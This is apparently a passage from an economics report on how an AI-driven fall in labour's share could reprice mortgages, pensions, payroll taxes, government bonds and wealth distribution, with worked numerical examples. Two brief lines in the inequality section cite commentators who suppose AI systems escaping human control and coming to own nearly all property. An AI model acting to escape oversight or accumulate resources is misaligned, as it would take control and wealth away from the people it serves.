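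The loans are also unusual, because all of them fall outside the federal "qualified mortgage" rules and many went to landlords or to people who documented their income with bank statements. They do not represent the typical salaried accountant. RiskSpan sells this kind of analysis. Its model estimates the effect of a permanent loss of work from periods in which most unemployed people eventually found jobs. The results are much more useful for comparing borrowers with different amounts of equity than for forecasting total losses.

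The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against a severe recession in which unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%. House prices fall 30% in this scenario, and the banks as a group stay above their minimum capital requirements, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The price fall is comparable to that in a wage-earning town on the fast path. However, the scenario lasts only two years and does not model AI replacing workers, so the test provides little evidence about loans to people whose pay never recovers.

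### Variable rates and full recourse

An American with a fixed-rate mortgage can have the same monthly payment for up to 30 years. In countries such as Australia, most borrowers have variable rates, so a collapse of labour's share could change their mortgage payments as well as their wages. If the rate on a 30-year, $400,000 loan started at 6%, the monthly payment of about $2,400 would rise to $2,935 at 8% or fall to $1,910 at 4%. Variable rates would therefore help workers with mortgages if saving by the rich pushed interest rates down, and hurt them if an investment boom pushed rates up.

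Martin (2026) reports in *Mortgage belt suburbs most exposed to AI job risk* that Australia's central bank raised its main rate to 4.85% in November 2026, the fifth increase of the year. Martin also describes an analysis in which the data firm FoundIt combined government estimates of AI's effect on jobs with census and mortgage data, and rated 45 areas of Sydney as high risk. In one of them, Kellyville-West, managers and professionals make up over half of employed residents, and owners have paid off the mortgage on only 17% of homes.

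FoundIt considers Brisbane safer, partly because many people who moved there from southern states brought substantial equity with them. Its head of research, Kent Lardner, expects slower wage growth to do more damage than redundancies, because stretched borrowers would find it harder to escape mortgage stress. FoundIt's analysis shows where trouble is possible but does not estimate how many people will default. In Britain, the Bank of England judges households resilient overall in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), but warns that higher interest rates and other costs are eroding some households' financial headroom.

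Australian and British lenders can generally pursue a borrower for any debt that remains after they sell her home, which economists call full recourse. Many US states limit this right. Recourse mainly affects who bears the loss. It seems to do little to stop people from walking away, since Ganong and Noel find almost no purely strategic defaults even in states where the lender can take only the home. After a 35% fall in price, the buyer who put 10% down would still owe $173,400. If she had gone from an $80,000 job to one paying $40,000, that would be more than four years of her new salary before tax. If she had no salary, the lender's right to pursue her would be worth little, because it is mostly a claim on the future pay she has just lost.

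## Pensions and the payroll tax base

Pensions, like mortgages, depend on somebody's future income. Pay-as-you-go pensions depend on the wages of current workers, and funded pensions depend on the returns on shares and bonds bought earlier. Some employers promise a fixed income and have to make up any shortfall in the fund, while people with individual accounts live on whatever their investments are worth.

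### When wages pay for pensions

Social Security, the US public pension programme, collects 12.4% of wages, half from workers and half from employers. It covers about 186 million workers and pays benefits to over 71 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Its main source of revenue is simple:

**Payroll tax revenue = tax rate × wage bill**

The table applies this to the three paths, starting from output of 100 and ignoring the cap on taxed earnings.

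| Path | Revenue at the start | Revenue at the end | Change | Final revenue as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 6.6 | 10.9 | +65% | 5.0% |
| Fast path | 6.6 | 4.4 | −32% | 2.5% |
| Fast path with slow growth | 6.6 | 3.0 | −54% | 2.5% |

On the fast path, payroll tax revenue falls by a third even though output rises 79%. Contributions to a pay-as-you-go pension system earn no interest. If the tax rate stays the same, the total available to retirees grows only as fast as the wage bill, so the wage bill's growth rate is in effect the return on their contributions. That return is 2.5% a year on the slow path and −3.8% on the fast path.

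Actual revenue is lower than in the table because the tax does not apply to benefits such as employers' health insurance or to earnings above a yearly limit. Wages and salaries are about 42% of GDP, and roughly 82.5% of covered earnings fall under the limit, so the tax raises about 4.3% of GDP. The limit also makes revenue depend on how earnings are distributed. If AI developers' pay rose sharply while clerks' pay fell, payroll tax revenue would drop even if total wages stayed the same.

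### Why benefits adjust too slowly

A fall in wages also reduces the pensions the government has promised to future retirees. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains that Social Security ties new retirees' benefits to wages, but raises existing benefits only in line with prices. A woman who retires today on $24,000 a year will keep that amount. If average pay falls by as much as the wage bill, someone with a similar career who retires ten years into the fast path will get about $16,200.

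Spending therefore falls much more slowly than revenue. In a simplified system, equal numbers of people retire each year, draw a pension for 20 years and initially all receive the same amount, which revenue just covers. After ten years on the fast path, revenue is down 32% but spending is down only 9%. To pay everyone in full, the government would have to raise the tax rate from 12.4% to 16.6%. If wages then stopped falling, the gap would close over the next 20 years as the older pensioners died. Indexing to wages eventually balances the system, but it does so by giving smaller pensions to people who also lost pay while working. Those who spent years without a job would get even less, because their recorded earnings would be lower.

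The gap would add to an existing one. CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) puts Social Security's 75-year shortfall at 4.42% of taxable payroll, and the retirement trust fund runs out in 2032.

### What the official forecasts assume

Social Security's Trustees publish optimistic, central and pessimistic projections, none of which allows for a long-run fall in labour's share. In all three, pay and self-employment income eventually settle at a constant fraction of GDP, because the Trustees believe that the shares of output "tend toward stable proportions in the long run" (Social Security Administration, *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report*, 2026).

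The same document gives reasons to doubt this. The fraction shrank by 0.34% a year between 1999 and 2024, and by 0.91% a year in the last five years of that period. If it kept shrinking by 0.34% a year for the 65 years that the long-run assumptions cover, pay would fall 20% relative to GDP. The slow path requires a decline of 1.4% a year. The pessimistic projection still has average real wages growing 0.53% a year, so it doesn't show what would happen if they fell.

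The Trustees mention AI only as support for a productivity forecast based on long historical averages. They expect any temporary boost from AI to help return productivity growth from its recent slow pace to the 1.63% a year they already assume. Slides from the Social Security Administration (2026) show average real earnings growing faster until 2036 than in the previous year's report, in line with faster productivity growth. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls the productivity assumption unpersuasive. The assumption offsets some of the bad news about fertility and immigration, but higher productivity helps the pension system only if workers receive their share of the gain.

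The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) also projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42% of GDP until 2036. It expects domestic corporate profits to fall from 11.3% of GDP to 10.0%, whereas an AI-driven shift of income to capital would raise that share. The forecast does include AI, which makes output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be (Fortune, 2026).

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) defends these assumptions. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is highly unlikely because displaced workers rarely leave the labour market for good. That is a fair reason to think the fast path is improbable. But displaced workers can all find new jobs and still receive a smaller share of output if those jobs pay less.

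### When an employer has promised the pension

An employer's pension promise is a debt, so its value today depends on the discount rate. Suppose a fund owes its pensioners an inflation-adjusted $10 million a year for 30 years. At a discount rate of 3%, that promise is worth $196 million. The fund holds this amount, 60% of it in shares and 40% in ten-year bonds.

| Interest rate | Share prices | Assets | Value of the promise | Surplus or deficit |
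|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | Unchanged | $196m | $196m | 0 |
| Rises to 5% | Up 50% | $243m | $154m | +$89m |
| Rises to 5% | Unchanged | $184m | $154m | +$30m |
| Falls to 1% | Up 50% | $270m | $258m | +$12m |
| Falls to 1% | Unchanged | $211m | $258m | −$47m |

An AI boom that raised both profits and interest rates would therefore be very good for this fund. The danger is that saving by the rich pushes rates down while the profits go to private companies that the fund doesn't own. Lower rates would then raise the present value of the pensions it owes by more than they raise the value of its bonds.

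The employer then has to make up the shortfall. Spread over ten years, $47 million is $4.7 million a year, or 12% of payroll for a firm with 500 employees on $80,000. If the firm has cut its staff to 100, it is 59% of payroll. That may not matter to a company that earns more from its machines than it used to spend on staff. But an accounting firm that has lost its clients to an AI company has neither the payroll nor the profits to cover the payments, so its pensioners depend on whatever is in the fund. Local governments face a similar problem if house prices and sales fall, because they pay teachers' pensions out of local taxes.

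Pension funds would also receive less new money. The Social Security Administration notes that employers' contributions to pensions of all kinds have stayed between 4.5% and 5.6% of total pay since the early 1970s. If they stayed in that range, contributions would fall with total pay, by about a third on the fast path.

### Individual accounts and the price of starting late

If share prices tripled, a 62-year-old with $400,000 of shares in an individual account would have $1.2 million, while a 25-year-old with an empty account would gain nothing. Whether the rise also hurts her future saving depends on its cause. If investors expect dividends to triple, she pays three times as much for three times the income and still earns the usual return. If investors have instead become willing to accept a lower return, she earns that lower return for her whole career.

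Suppose she earns $50,000, invests 10% of her pay each year and retires after 40 years. The table shows what she ends up with, after inflation.

| Her pay | Shares return 7% a year | Shares return 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $50,000 | $998,000 | $604,000 |
| Falls 3.8% a year for ten years, then stays flat | $772,000 | $457,000 |

Falling pay reduces her pension by about a quarter in either column, and the lower return reduces it by about 40%. She could avoid some of this loss only by saving more out of a shrinking salary.

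### How automation could make later generations poorer

If many young people are in her position, the whole economy may end up with less capital. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff made this argument in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) and later developed it with co-authors. They use an overlapping-generations model, in which people work and save when young and live off their savings when old. Smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and raise the incomes of older people, who own capital and have skills. The young then have less to invest in machines or in their own training, so the next generation starts out with less of both and earns even less.

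In a simplified version with invented numbers, the young save half of what they receive, and their savings are the next generation's entire capital stock. Before automation, output is 100 and wages are two-thirds of it. Automation then raises output by 20% but cuts labour's share to 40%.

| Generation | Wages, no transfers | Output, no transfers | Output, with transfers to the young |
|---|---|---|---|
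| Before automation | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| First | 48 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 39 | 99 | 134 |
| Third | 35 | 88 | 143 |
| Long run | 29 | 73 | 158 |

Without transfers, the income of the first generation of owners jumps from 33 to 72, but they spend it, and each later generation inherits fewer machines. The technology ends up making the economy 27% smaller, though it could have made everybody richer.

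The remedy is to tax the old who gain from automation and give the money to the young. In the last column, the government tops up the income of the young to two-thirds of output. The first owners pay 32 but still have 40, which is more than before automation. Every later generation is better off too. This assumes the tax does not discourage saving.

Pay-as-you-go pensions move money from young workers to the old. Raising the payroll tax to 16.6% to close the pension gap would leave the young with even less to save and make people more expensive to employ relative to machines. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing payroll taxes would reduce the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%, so raising them would encourage firms to automate.

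The gloomy result depends on nobody saving out of profits. In Caballero's model, rich owners save more as labour's share falls, and the capital stock grows. In Yango's model, working-age people receive company dividends and can save from these as well as from their wages. Yango finds that AI makes people better off in the case where it raises wages, so this does not refute Sachs and Kotlikoff's argument about machines that replace the young. In that case too, the economy keeps its capital if owners invest their gains or leave them to their children, although young people without rich parents still own little of it.

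### What happens to the rest of the tax base

Income tax also comes largely from wages. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* reports that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024. That share overstates the dependence on wages, because individuals also pay tax on dividends and capital gains. In RAND's simulations, taxes on higher corporate profits would not make up for the lost taxes on labour unless the government raised corporate tax rates significantly. If competition made AI cheap, there would also be less profit to tax.

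Most rich countries tax labour significantly more heavily than capital (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*), so they collect less when income moves from labour to capital. Dynan and colleagues put the tax rate on the extra capital income from AI at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% on all the income of the richest fifth of households. The rate is low partly because companies can deduct the cost of new equipment and partly because investors can put off capital gains tax for years.

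As a rough illustration, suppose the government takes 25% of labour income and 15% of all other income. On the fast path, its revenue falls from 20.3% of output to 17%, but output grows so much that revenue still rises by 50% in real terms. If output grows only 2% a year, revenue hardly changes. The fast path would therefore badly weaken the payroll tax without bankrupting the government. Congress could fund Social Security from other taxes, but it would have to abandon the principle that the programme finances itself.

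### Taxing consumption and capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what governments should tax as labour's share shrinks. They start with the most that a tax on labour could ever raise, allowing for the fact that people work less when the rate is higher:

**Maximum revenue / output = labour share / (1 + labour supply elasticity × labour share)**

If the elasticity of hours worked with respect to take-home pay is 0.5, a tax on labour income can raise at most 42% of output when labour's share is 53%. When the share is 20%, it can raise at most 18%, and that requires a tax rate of 91%. US taxes of all kinds currently raise about 25% of GDP.

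Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend moving to taxes on consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, since people eventually pay it on whatever they spend. It doesn't penalise saving, because the rate is the same whether someone spends her money now or in 20 years. They would tax the ordinary return to capital, which does penalise saving, only if evasion or other practical problems limited the consumption tax. They would heavily tax economic rents, such as income from land or a monopoly, because the owner does not need that income as an incentive.

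By one estimate, replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. A retiree with $400,000 in her account could then buy only $291,000 worth of goods, a loss of 27%, even if share prices did not move. Her Social Security benefit would be safer, because it would rise with consumer prices if the tax pushed them up. An unexpected consumption tax would therefore take money from people with funded pensions and help finance pay-as-you-go pensions.

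A tax on capital income would instead lower asset prices. If investors still required the same return after tax, a new 20% tax on dividends would cut the price of a $100 share to $80. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) suggests that Congress may well shift more of the tax burden onto capital if AI takes people's jobs.

Consumption taxes fall on spending, and the largest owners of capital spend little of their income. At a rate of 37.5%, an accountant who spends her whole $80,000 income pays 27% of it in tax, while an owner who receives $10 million and spends $1 million pays less than 3%. Korinek and Lockwood answer that the rest of the owner's money is taxed when somebody spends it and earns a return in the meantime, so the government loses nothing by waiting. This works only if somebody eventually spends it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive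 Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect nearly all income to end up with the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. They conclude that only policies that spread ownership of this capital, or tax its income and share out the proceeds, would permanently reduce inequality.

Korinek and Lockwood accept part of this for a later stage, when AI systems use most of what they produce for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future, because a higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. Until then, they favour public investment funds that buy stakes in AI companies early, which would give people without savings a share of the gains.

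Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the change would be less radical than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and US tax breaks for saving make the income tax work much like a consumption tax for most households. Taxes on capital are also common, which he thinks is because they help make the economic system seem legitimate. He is more worried about people who lose their careers, and would rather subsidise work than pay everyone a basic income. He also asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them.

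### What a weaker tax base does to government bonds

A government bond is a claim on future taxes. CBO (2026) projects that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, and Dynan and colleagues use its longer projection, which reaches 175% after three decades. AI could slow this rise. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that an exceptional productivity boom could cut the yearly deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but side effects such as longer lives, support for displaced workers and the shift of income to capital could cancel more than half of that cut. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates at most $216 billion of extra revenue in 2030, or 3.3%, and less if the growth favours capital.

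Dynan and colleagues isolate how the distribution of income gains affects government debt. In their most extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 35% larger after 30 years. If rich workers and owners share the gains, debt ends up lower than otherwise by 94% of GDP. If owners get all the gains, the reduction is only 49% of GDP. Growth still lowers debt in this second case, but total pay stays roughly flat rather than shrinking. A labour share of 53% would fall to about 39%, close to its level at the end of the slow path.

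For the faster paths, the debt can be worked out year by year:

**New debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest**

The table starts from debt of 101% of GDP and a deficit before interest of 2.6%. That deficit widens by 3.3 points over ten years, the revenue lost in the earlier illustration, while spending grows in line with output.

| Path | Growth | Interest rate after inflation | Debt after ten years |
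|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 6% | 3% | 115% |
| Fast path | 6% | 7% | 157% |
| Fast path with slow growth | 2% | 3% | 157% |
| Fast path with slow growth | 2% | 1% | 134% |

Fast growth protects bondholders only if interest rates don't rise with it. The assumption that spending grows with output may be too pessimistic, since pensions already in payment would not. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, AI growth reduces debt by 39% of GDP, and about three-quarters of the reduction comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Voters might not accept this slower growth in spending if millions of people had lost their jobs.

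If investors came to doubt that the government would raise other taxes in time, they would demand a higher yield, and existing bonds would lose value. As the government refinanced old debt, each extra percentage point of yield would also add about 1% of GDP a year to its interest bill. Andrews and Farboodi's data on default insurance give no sign that investors expect this yet.

A government that borrows in its own currency could also let inflation reduce the real value of its debt. Retirees on Social Security would have some protection, because their benefits rise with prices. People who hold bonds that aren't indexed to inflation would lose, including many who bought them through a pension fund because they wanted a safe income.

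## Who gains and who loses when assets reprice

Pension funds and retirement accounts give many workers a small stake in company profits, but the richest tenth of American households own most of the stock market. They own 88% of the stocks and mutual funds held outside those accounts, according to Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026 reported in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026). The next 40% of households own 11%, and the bottom half own 0.6%. Counting retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share to about 82%.

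An average household in the top tenth therefore owns about 32 times as much stock as an average household in the next 40%. The share of stocks and mutual funds held by that next 40% fell from 21% in late 2002 to 11.6% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Only 19% of families owned individual stocks in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). If share prices tripled, a family with that holding would gain $60,000, less than one year of the accountant's salary.

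Rising share prices have already concentrated wealth. The richest 1% now hold a record 32.5% of US household wealth, while the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent increase mainly to three years of stock market gains. The top 0.1% have more than doubled their wealth since 2019, while the rest of the top 1% have increased theirs by 68% (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

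### House prices against share prices

Most middle-class wealth is in housing. In *Income and Wealth Inequality in America, 1949–2016*, Kuhn, Schularick and Steins (2020) use old household surveys to show that the wealth gap between the middle class and the rich narrows when house prices rise faster than share prices and widens when shares do better. Before 2007, rising house prices kept middle-class wealth growing roughly in line with that of the rich, although middle-class incomes grew much more slowly. Then house prices crashed and the stock market recovered first, which caused the largest jump in wealth inequality since the Second World War.

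Mortgages magnify these effects, because the debt stays the same when the home's price changes. The table compares three invented households.

| Household | Net wealth | Homes up 20% | Shares up 20% | Homes down 35%, shares triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 home, $250,000 mortgage | $150,000 | +53% | 0% | −93% |
| The same, plus $180,000 of shares | $330,000 | +24% | +11% | +67% |
| $1 million home, $5 million of shares | $6 million | +3% | +17% | +161% |

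In the period Kuhn and colleagues studied, housing booms often offset some of the effect of stock market booms on wealth inequality. On the fast path, housing and shares could both widen the gap. Homes whose prices depend on local wages would lose value while shares rose, so a household whose only asset was a mortgaged home could lose almost everything it had saved. The richest household might do even better than the last column shows, because its home is probably in a neighbourhood where prices depend on other rich buyers.

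### When a higher price makes someone better off

A family whose house doubles in price has twice as much wealth on paper, but it still lives in the same house. Fagereng, Gomez, Gouin-Bonenfant and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, work out who really benefits when an asset's price rises but the income it pays does not:

**Gain = present value of (amount of the asset sold each year, minus amount bought × rise in price)**

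A person's gain or loss from a change in asset prices is the price change multiplied by the difference between their sales and purchases. When prices rise, people gain if they will sell more than they buy, lose if they will buy more than they sell, and are unaffected if they do neither.

Suppose prices rise 20% for good because investors accept a lower return, and future gains are worth 5% less for each year of waiting.

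- **A retiree** has $400,000 of shares and plans to sell $20,000 worth a year for 20 years. She gets an extra $4,000 a year, which is worth about $50,000 today. Her account statement shows a gain of $80,000.
- **A homeowner** has a $480,000 house and never moves. She gains $96,000 on paper and nothing in practice, unless she borrows against the house. If she planned to move to a home half as expensive in ten years' time, she would gain about $29,000.
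- **A 25-year-old** without savings has to pay $1,200 for shares that used to cost $1,000. If she sells them at 65, she gets $200 more than she otherwise would have, but that is worth only $28 today. She loses $172 on each purchase of this size.

Fagereng and colleagues apply the formula to Norwegian financial transaction records from 1994 to 2019. They find that rising asset prices moved welfare from the young to the old and from the poor to the wealthy. But to the extent that the wealthy never sold their assets, they gained less than the increase in those assets' value.

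A collapse of labour's share would also change the income that assets pay, which this formula holds fixed. If share prices rise 20% because all future dividends are 20% higher, the retiree gains the full $80,000 whether or not she sells. The 25-year-old loses nothing on the shares, because they still earn the usual return, but she loses the pay that now goes to other people as dividends. If rents rise, the homeowner still gains nothing, because the extra rent she avoids is matched by the extra cost of living anywhere similar, while a tenant in the same street pays more.

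Who gains from a boom therefore depends on its cause. If share prices rise because expected profits have risen, the people who already own shares gain, but if they rise because investors accept lower returns, the gains go to owners who are about to sell. Greenwald and colleagues' estimates suggest that Americans have experienced both kinds of boom since 1989.

### How automation makes fortunes grow faster

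These are one-off gains and losses. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that automation also raises the return on wealth year after year, so large fortunes pull further away from small ones. In their model, families build up wealth until something breaks up the fortune, such as a spendthrift heir, and the family starts again with only its wages. Automation makes firms want more capital, and owners supply it only if they earn more on it. In the simplest version, without economic growth,

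**Return on wealth = impatience + curvature of utility × yearly chance that a fortune breaks up × capital's share of income**

If everyone also earns the same wage, the model implies a short rule for inequality:

**Top 1%'s share of income = 0.01^(1 − capital's share)**

The table uses impatience of 2%, a curvature of 2 and a 3% chance of a break-up each year, and counts all non-wage income as capital income.

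| Capital's share of income | Return on wealth | Top 1%'s share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (today) | 4.8% | 9% |
| 60% (end of the slow path) | 5.6% | 16% |
| 80% (end of the fast path) | 6.8% | 40% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 79% |

The first row is too low for the United States because it leaves out differences in pay. The other rows show where the economy would end up after generations, because fortunes in this example grow only 1% to 3% a year. Still, most of the increase in inequality comes after labour's share has fallen a long way, so past experience may be a poor guide.

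An obvious objection is that safe interest rates fell during decades of automation. Moll and colleagues respond with a version of the model with several assets, in which the return on bonds can fall while the return on business capital does not. Their prediction still conflicts with Caballero's, in which owners accept a lower return as they get richer.

### Trammell and Patel's case for inequality without limit

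If capital's share reached 100%, the rule would give the top 1% everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital and labour were complements, but would be right under full automation.

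The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Income inequality could rise even further because people hold different assets. Poorer people's wealth is mostly in things like ordinary houses, which would do little to help an automated economy grow. Stocks would pay more, and the Gini coefficient for stock ownership is well above 0.9.

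Inequality could stabilise at that extreme level if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, but otherwise it would keep growing. Suppose one family earns 7% on its wealth and saves 80% of that income, while another earns 5% and saves half. Their fortunes grow 5.6% and 2.5% a year, so the ratio between them more than quadruples over 50 years. Today a child of the second family could catch up by earning a high salary, but full automation would eliminate such salaries. Poor countries would lose a similar route out of poverty, because they have grown by bringing modern equipment to underused workers.

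Private markets are one reason to expect the gap in returns to last. Young companies often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology, and publishing the details would help its rivals. Companies also list partly to raise money from ordinary investors, so they would have less reason to list if those investors had little money left, which could widen the gap further.

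Small investors can still get some exposure to private companies, because listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in them. AI could also make it cheaper to value private companies or to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel acknowledge both points but doubt that the gap would close entirely. Even a small gap would be enough for their conclusion, as long as it never closes or reverses.

### Whether capital would take everything

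In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, he explains, that happens only if capital accumulates for ever. Each additional machine would have to earn more than depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, however many machines already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a machine has to earn more than 33% a year. If returns drop below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

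This argument gives good reason to doubt that inequality would grow without limit, but it doesn't rule out very high inequality. Under the rule from Moll and colleagues' model, an 80% share for capital is enough to give the top 1% about 40% of income. Fast depreciation also limits inequality less than it seems to. When next year's server does more for the same price, the owner of this year's server loses money, but each new dollar of investment buys more computing.

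Albrecht's second objection is that a tax on capital, which Trammell and Patel consider essential, would hurt workers. Suppose savers always insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes a fifth of their return, capital has to earn 5% before tax. Firms then install fewer machines, which lowers wages. Workers eventually lose as much in wages as a small tax collects, and more than a large tax collects, so giving them the revenue would at best make up for their lost wages.

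Albrecht's result depends on savers refusing to accept a return below 4%. In Moll and colleagues' model, savers hold less wealth when returns fall but still save some, so owners bear part of the tax. If rich people are more patient, as in Caballero's model, workers could do even worse than in Albrecht's example. Owners can't undo the data centres they have already built, so they bear most of an unexpected tax at first. Once labour contributes almost nothing to output, there are hardly any wages left for the tax to reduce, though it would still slow growth. Albrecht's warning is therefore most relevant to the long middle of the transition, when both people and machines contribute substantially to output.

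### Whether ownership would matter

The technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether anyone would need to own robots that can make everything. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that such robots would give everyone what they want, and that people would still want things made by other people. He notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% do now, because new kinds of work replaced the old.

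Cheap goods help only people who have some money. Someone with no wage, assets or public support cannot buy even cheap bread, and she would still have to outbid the owners of capital for somewhere to live. Displaced farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not yet do, so the farming comparison holds only if such jobs will still exist, which is the point in dispute. Thompson's point about human-made things is stronger, but the earlier figures on arts and entertainment showed that demand for them would have to grow enormously.

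Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees in *Dos Capital* that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises. He objects to their unstated premises that people will stay in control of far more capable AI systems, remain the main owners of capital, and be able to rely on property law indefinitely. If AI systems could own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. He is also less troubled by inequality itself, because a very small tax could make everybody comfortable in so rich a world, although people without capital would die if nobody provided for them. His main worry about concentrated wealth is that it buys political power.

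These objections are strongest for the distant future that Trammell and Patel describe. The fast path takes only ten years, and courts and tax offices might still work much as they do today when it ends. But doubts about whether owners will keep their property would lower prices well before anyone lost anything. The share in the earlier example costs $100, but investors would pay only about $71 if they thought there was a 2% chance each year of losing it without compensation. A forecast that owners will receive nearly all income therefore does not by itself justify very high share prices.

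### Spreading ownership before and after prices rise

If ownership decides who gains, governments could try to spread it more widely. Timing matters because anyone who buys after the news pays in full for the future profits. For example, if shares jump from $100 to $500 when investors become convinced that the economy is on the fast path, which is roughly the jump in the most generous earlier calculation, a later buyer pays $500 for the same share.

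| Policy | Enacted before the jump | Enacted after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund borrows $100 billion to buy shares | Gains $400 billion | Earns only the ordinary return |
| Government gives a child $1,000 of shares | She has $5,000 | She has $1,000 |
| Government taxes dividends at 20% | Share price falls to $80, then jumps to $400 | Share price falls from $500 to $400 |

A public wealth fund that buys shares at the market price is a good way to share gains that investors do not yet expect. If the fund buys after investors expect those gains, its shares still return more than government debt on average, but the extra return is compensation for risk, and taxpayers would bear the losses if the boom failed. Buying early is also risky, because the government will have borrowed $100 billion for an ordinary investment if the fast path never arrives or the profits go to private companies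 whose shares the fund cannot buy.

A fund set up late can still work if it doesn't pay for its shares. The government could tax shareholders in shares instead of cash. For example, it could require a company with 100 shares to issue ten new ones to the fund, which would leave existing owners with about 91% of the company.

Capital grants have the same problem with timing. Under a 2025 law, the US government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. A child who already had the account would benefit from a fivefold jump in share prices, but one who received $1,000 afterwards would get a fifth as many shares. A $5,000 grant would buy as many shares as before, but someone would have to pay the extra $4,000. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. They expect this to reduce saving by less than other taxes on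 capital would, partly because about half of the money in bequests was set aside in case the person lived longer.

Taxes on capital can raise money after prices have risen, but they may take it from people who didn't gain from the rise. If a retiree who bought shares at $100 sells them at $500 to a young worker's pension fund, a later tax on dividends costs the fund $100 a share and leaves the retiree's gain untouched. A tax on capital gains would fall on the retiree instead, but owners can delay paying it by not selling. In the United States, an owner who never sells can leave shares to her heirs without anyone paying income tax on the gain.

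Announcing a tax early avoids some of this unfairness, because later buyers pay a price that already allows for it. In Chen's model, for example, the expectation of transfers more than halved the price of AI stocks. Waiting also gives owners more time to move their capital or use their wealth to influence the law. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors put all their new money into a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much capital as a high-tax one after about a decade at a return of 5%, but after only a year at a return of 100%.

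A land tax can raise revenue whenever it is introduced, because land cannot be moved and taxing it does not reduce its supply, but the timing determines who loses. If a tax took half the land's rent, a $480,000 home on land worth $240,000 would fall in price to $360,000, and a recent buyer with a 10% down payment would owe $72,000 more than the home was worth. The government could spare her by taxing only increases in land value after a set date, but if it waited until prices had risen, it would miss most of the gain. Land taxes alone would also raise too little to offset a collapse of labour's share. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, excluding urban land, account for no more than about 5% of world income, which is the most that a tax on them could raise.

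## Whether repricing could derail the transition

Falling asset prices could disrupt the move to an automated economy in two scenarios that people often confuse. In the first, AI succeeds, companies replace workers and wages fall. In the second, the AI boom fails, data centres earn less than they cost and share prices fall.

| | AI succeeds and wages fall | The AI boom fails |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Rise, at least at first | Fall at AI companies and their suppliers |
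| Wages | Fall as machines replace workers | Fall if a recession follows |
| Borrowers in trouble | Households with mortgages | AI companies and their suppliers |
| How long the loss lasts | Perhaps for good | Usually until the economy recovers |

A failed boom could also speed up the loss of wages, because companies tend to automate during recessions.

### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of AI succeeding and causing a crash is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, who had suggested the idea. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

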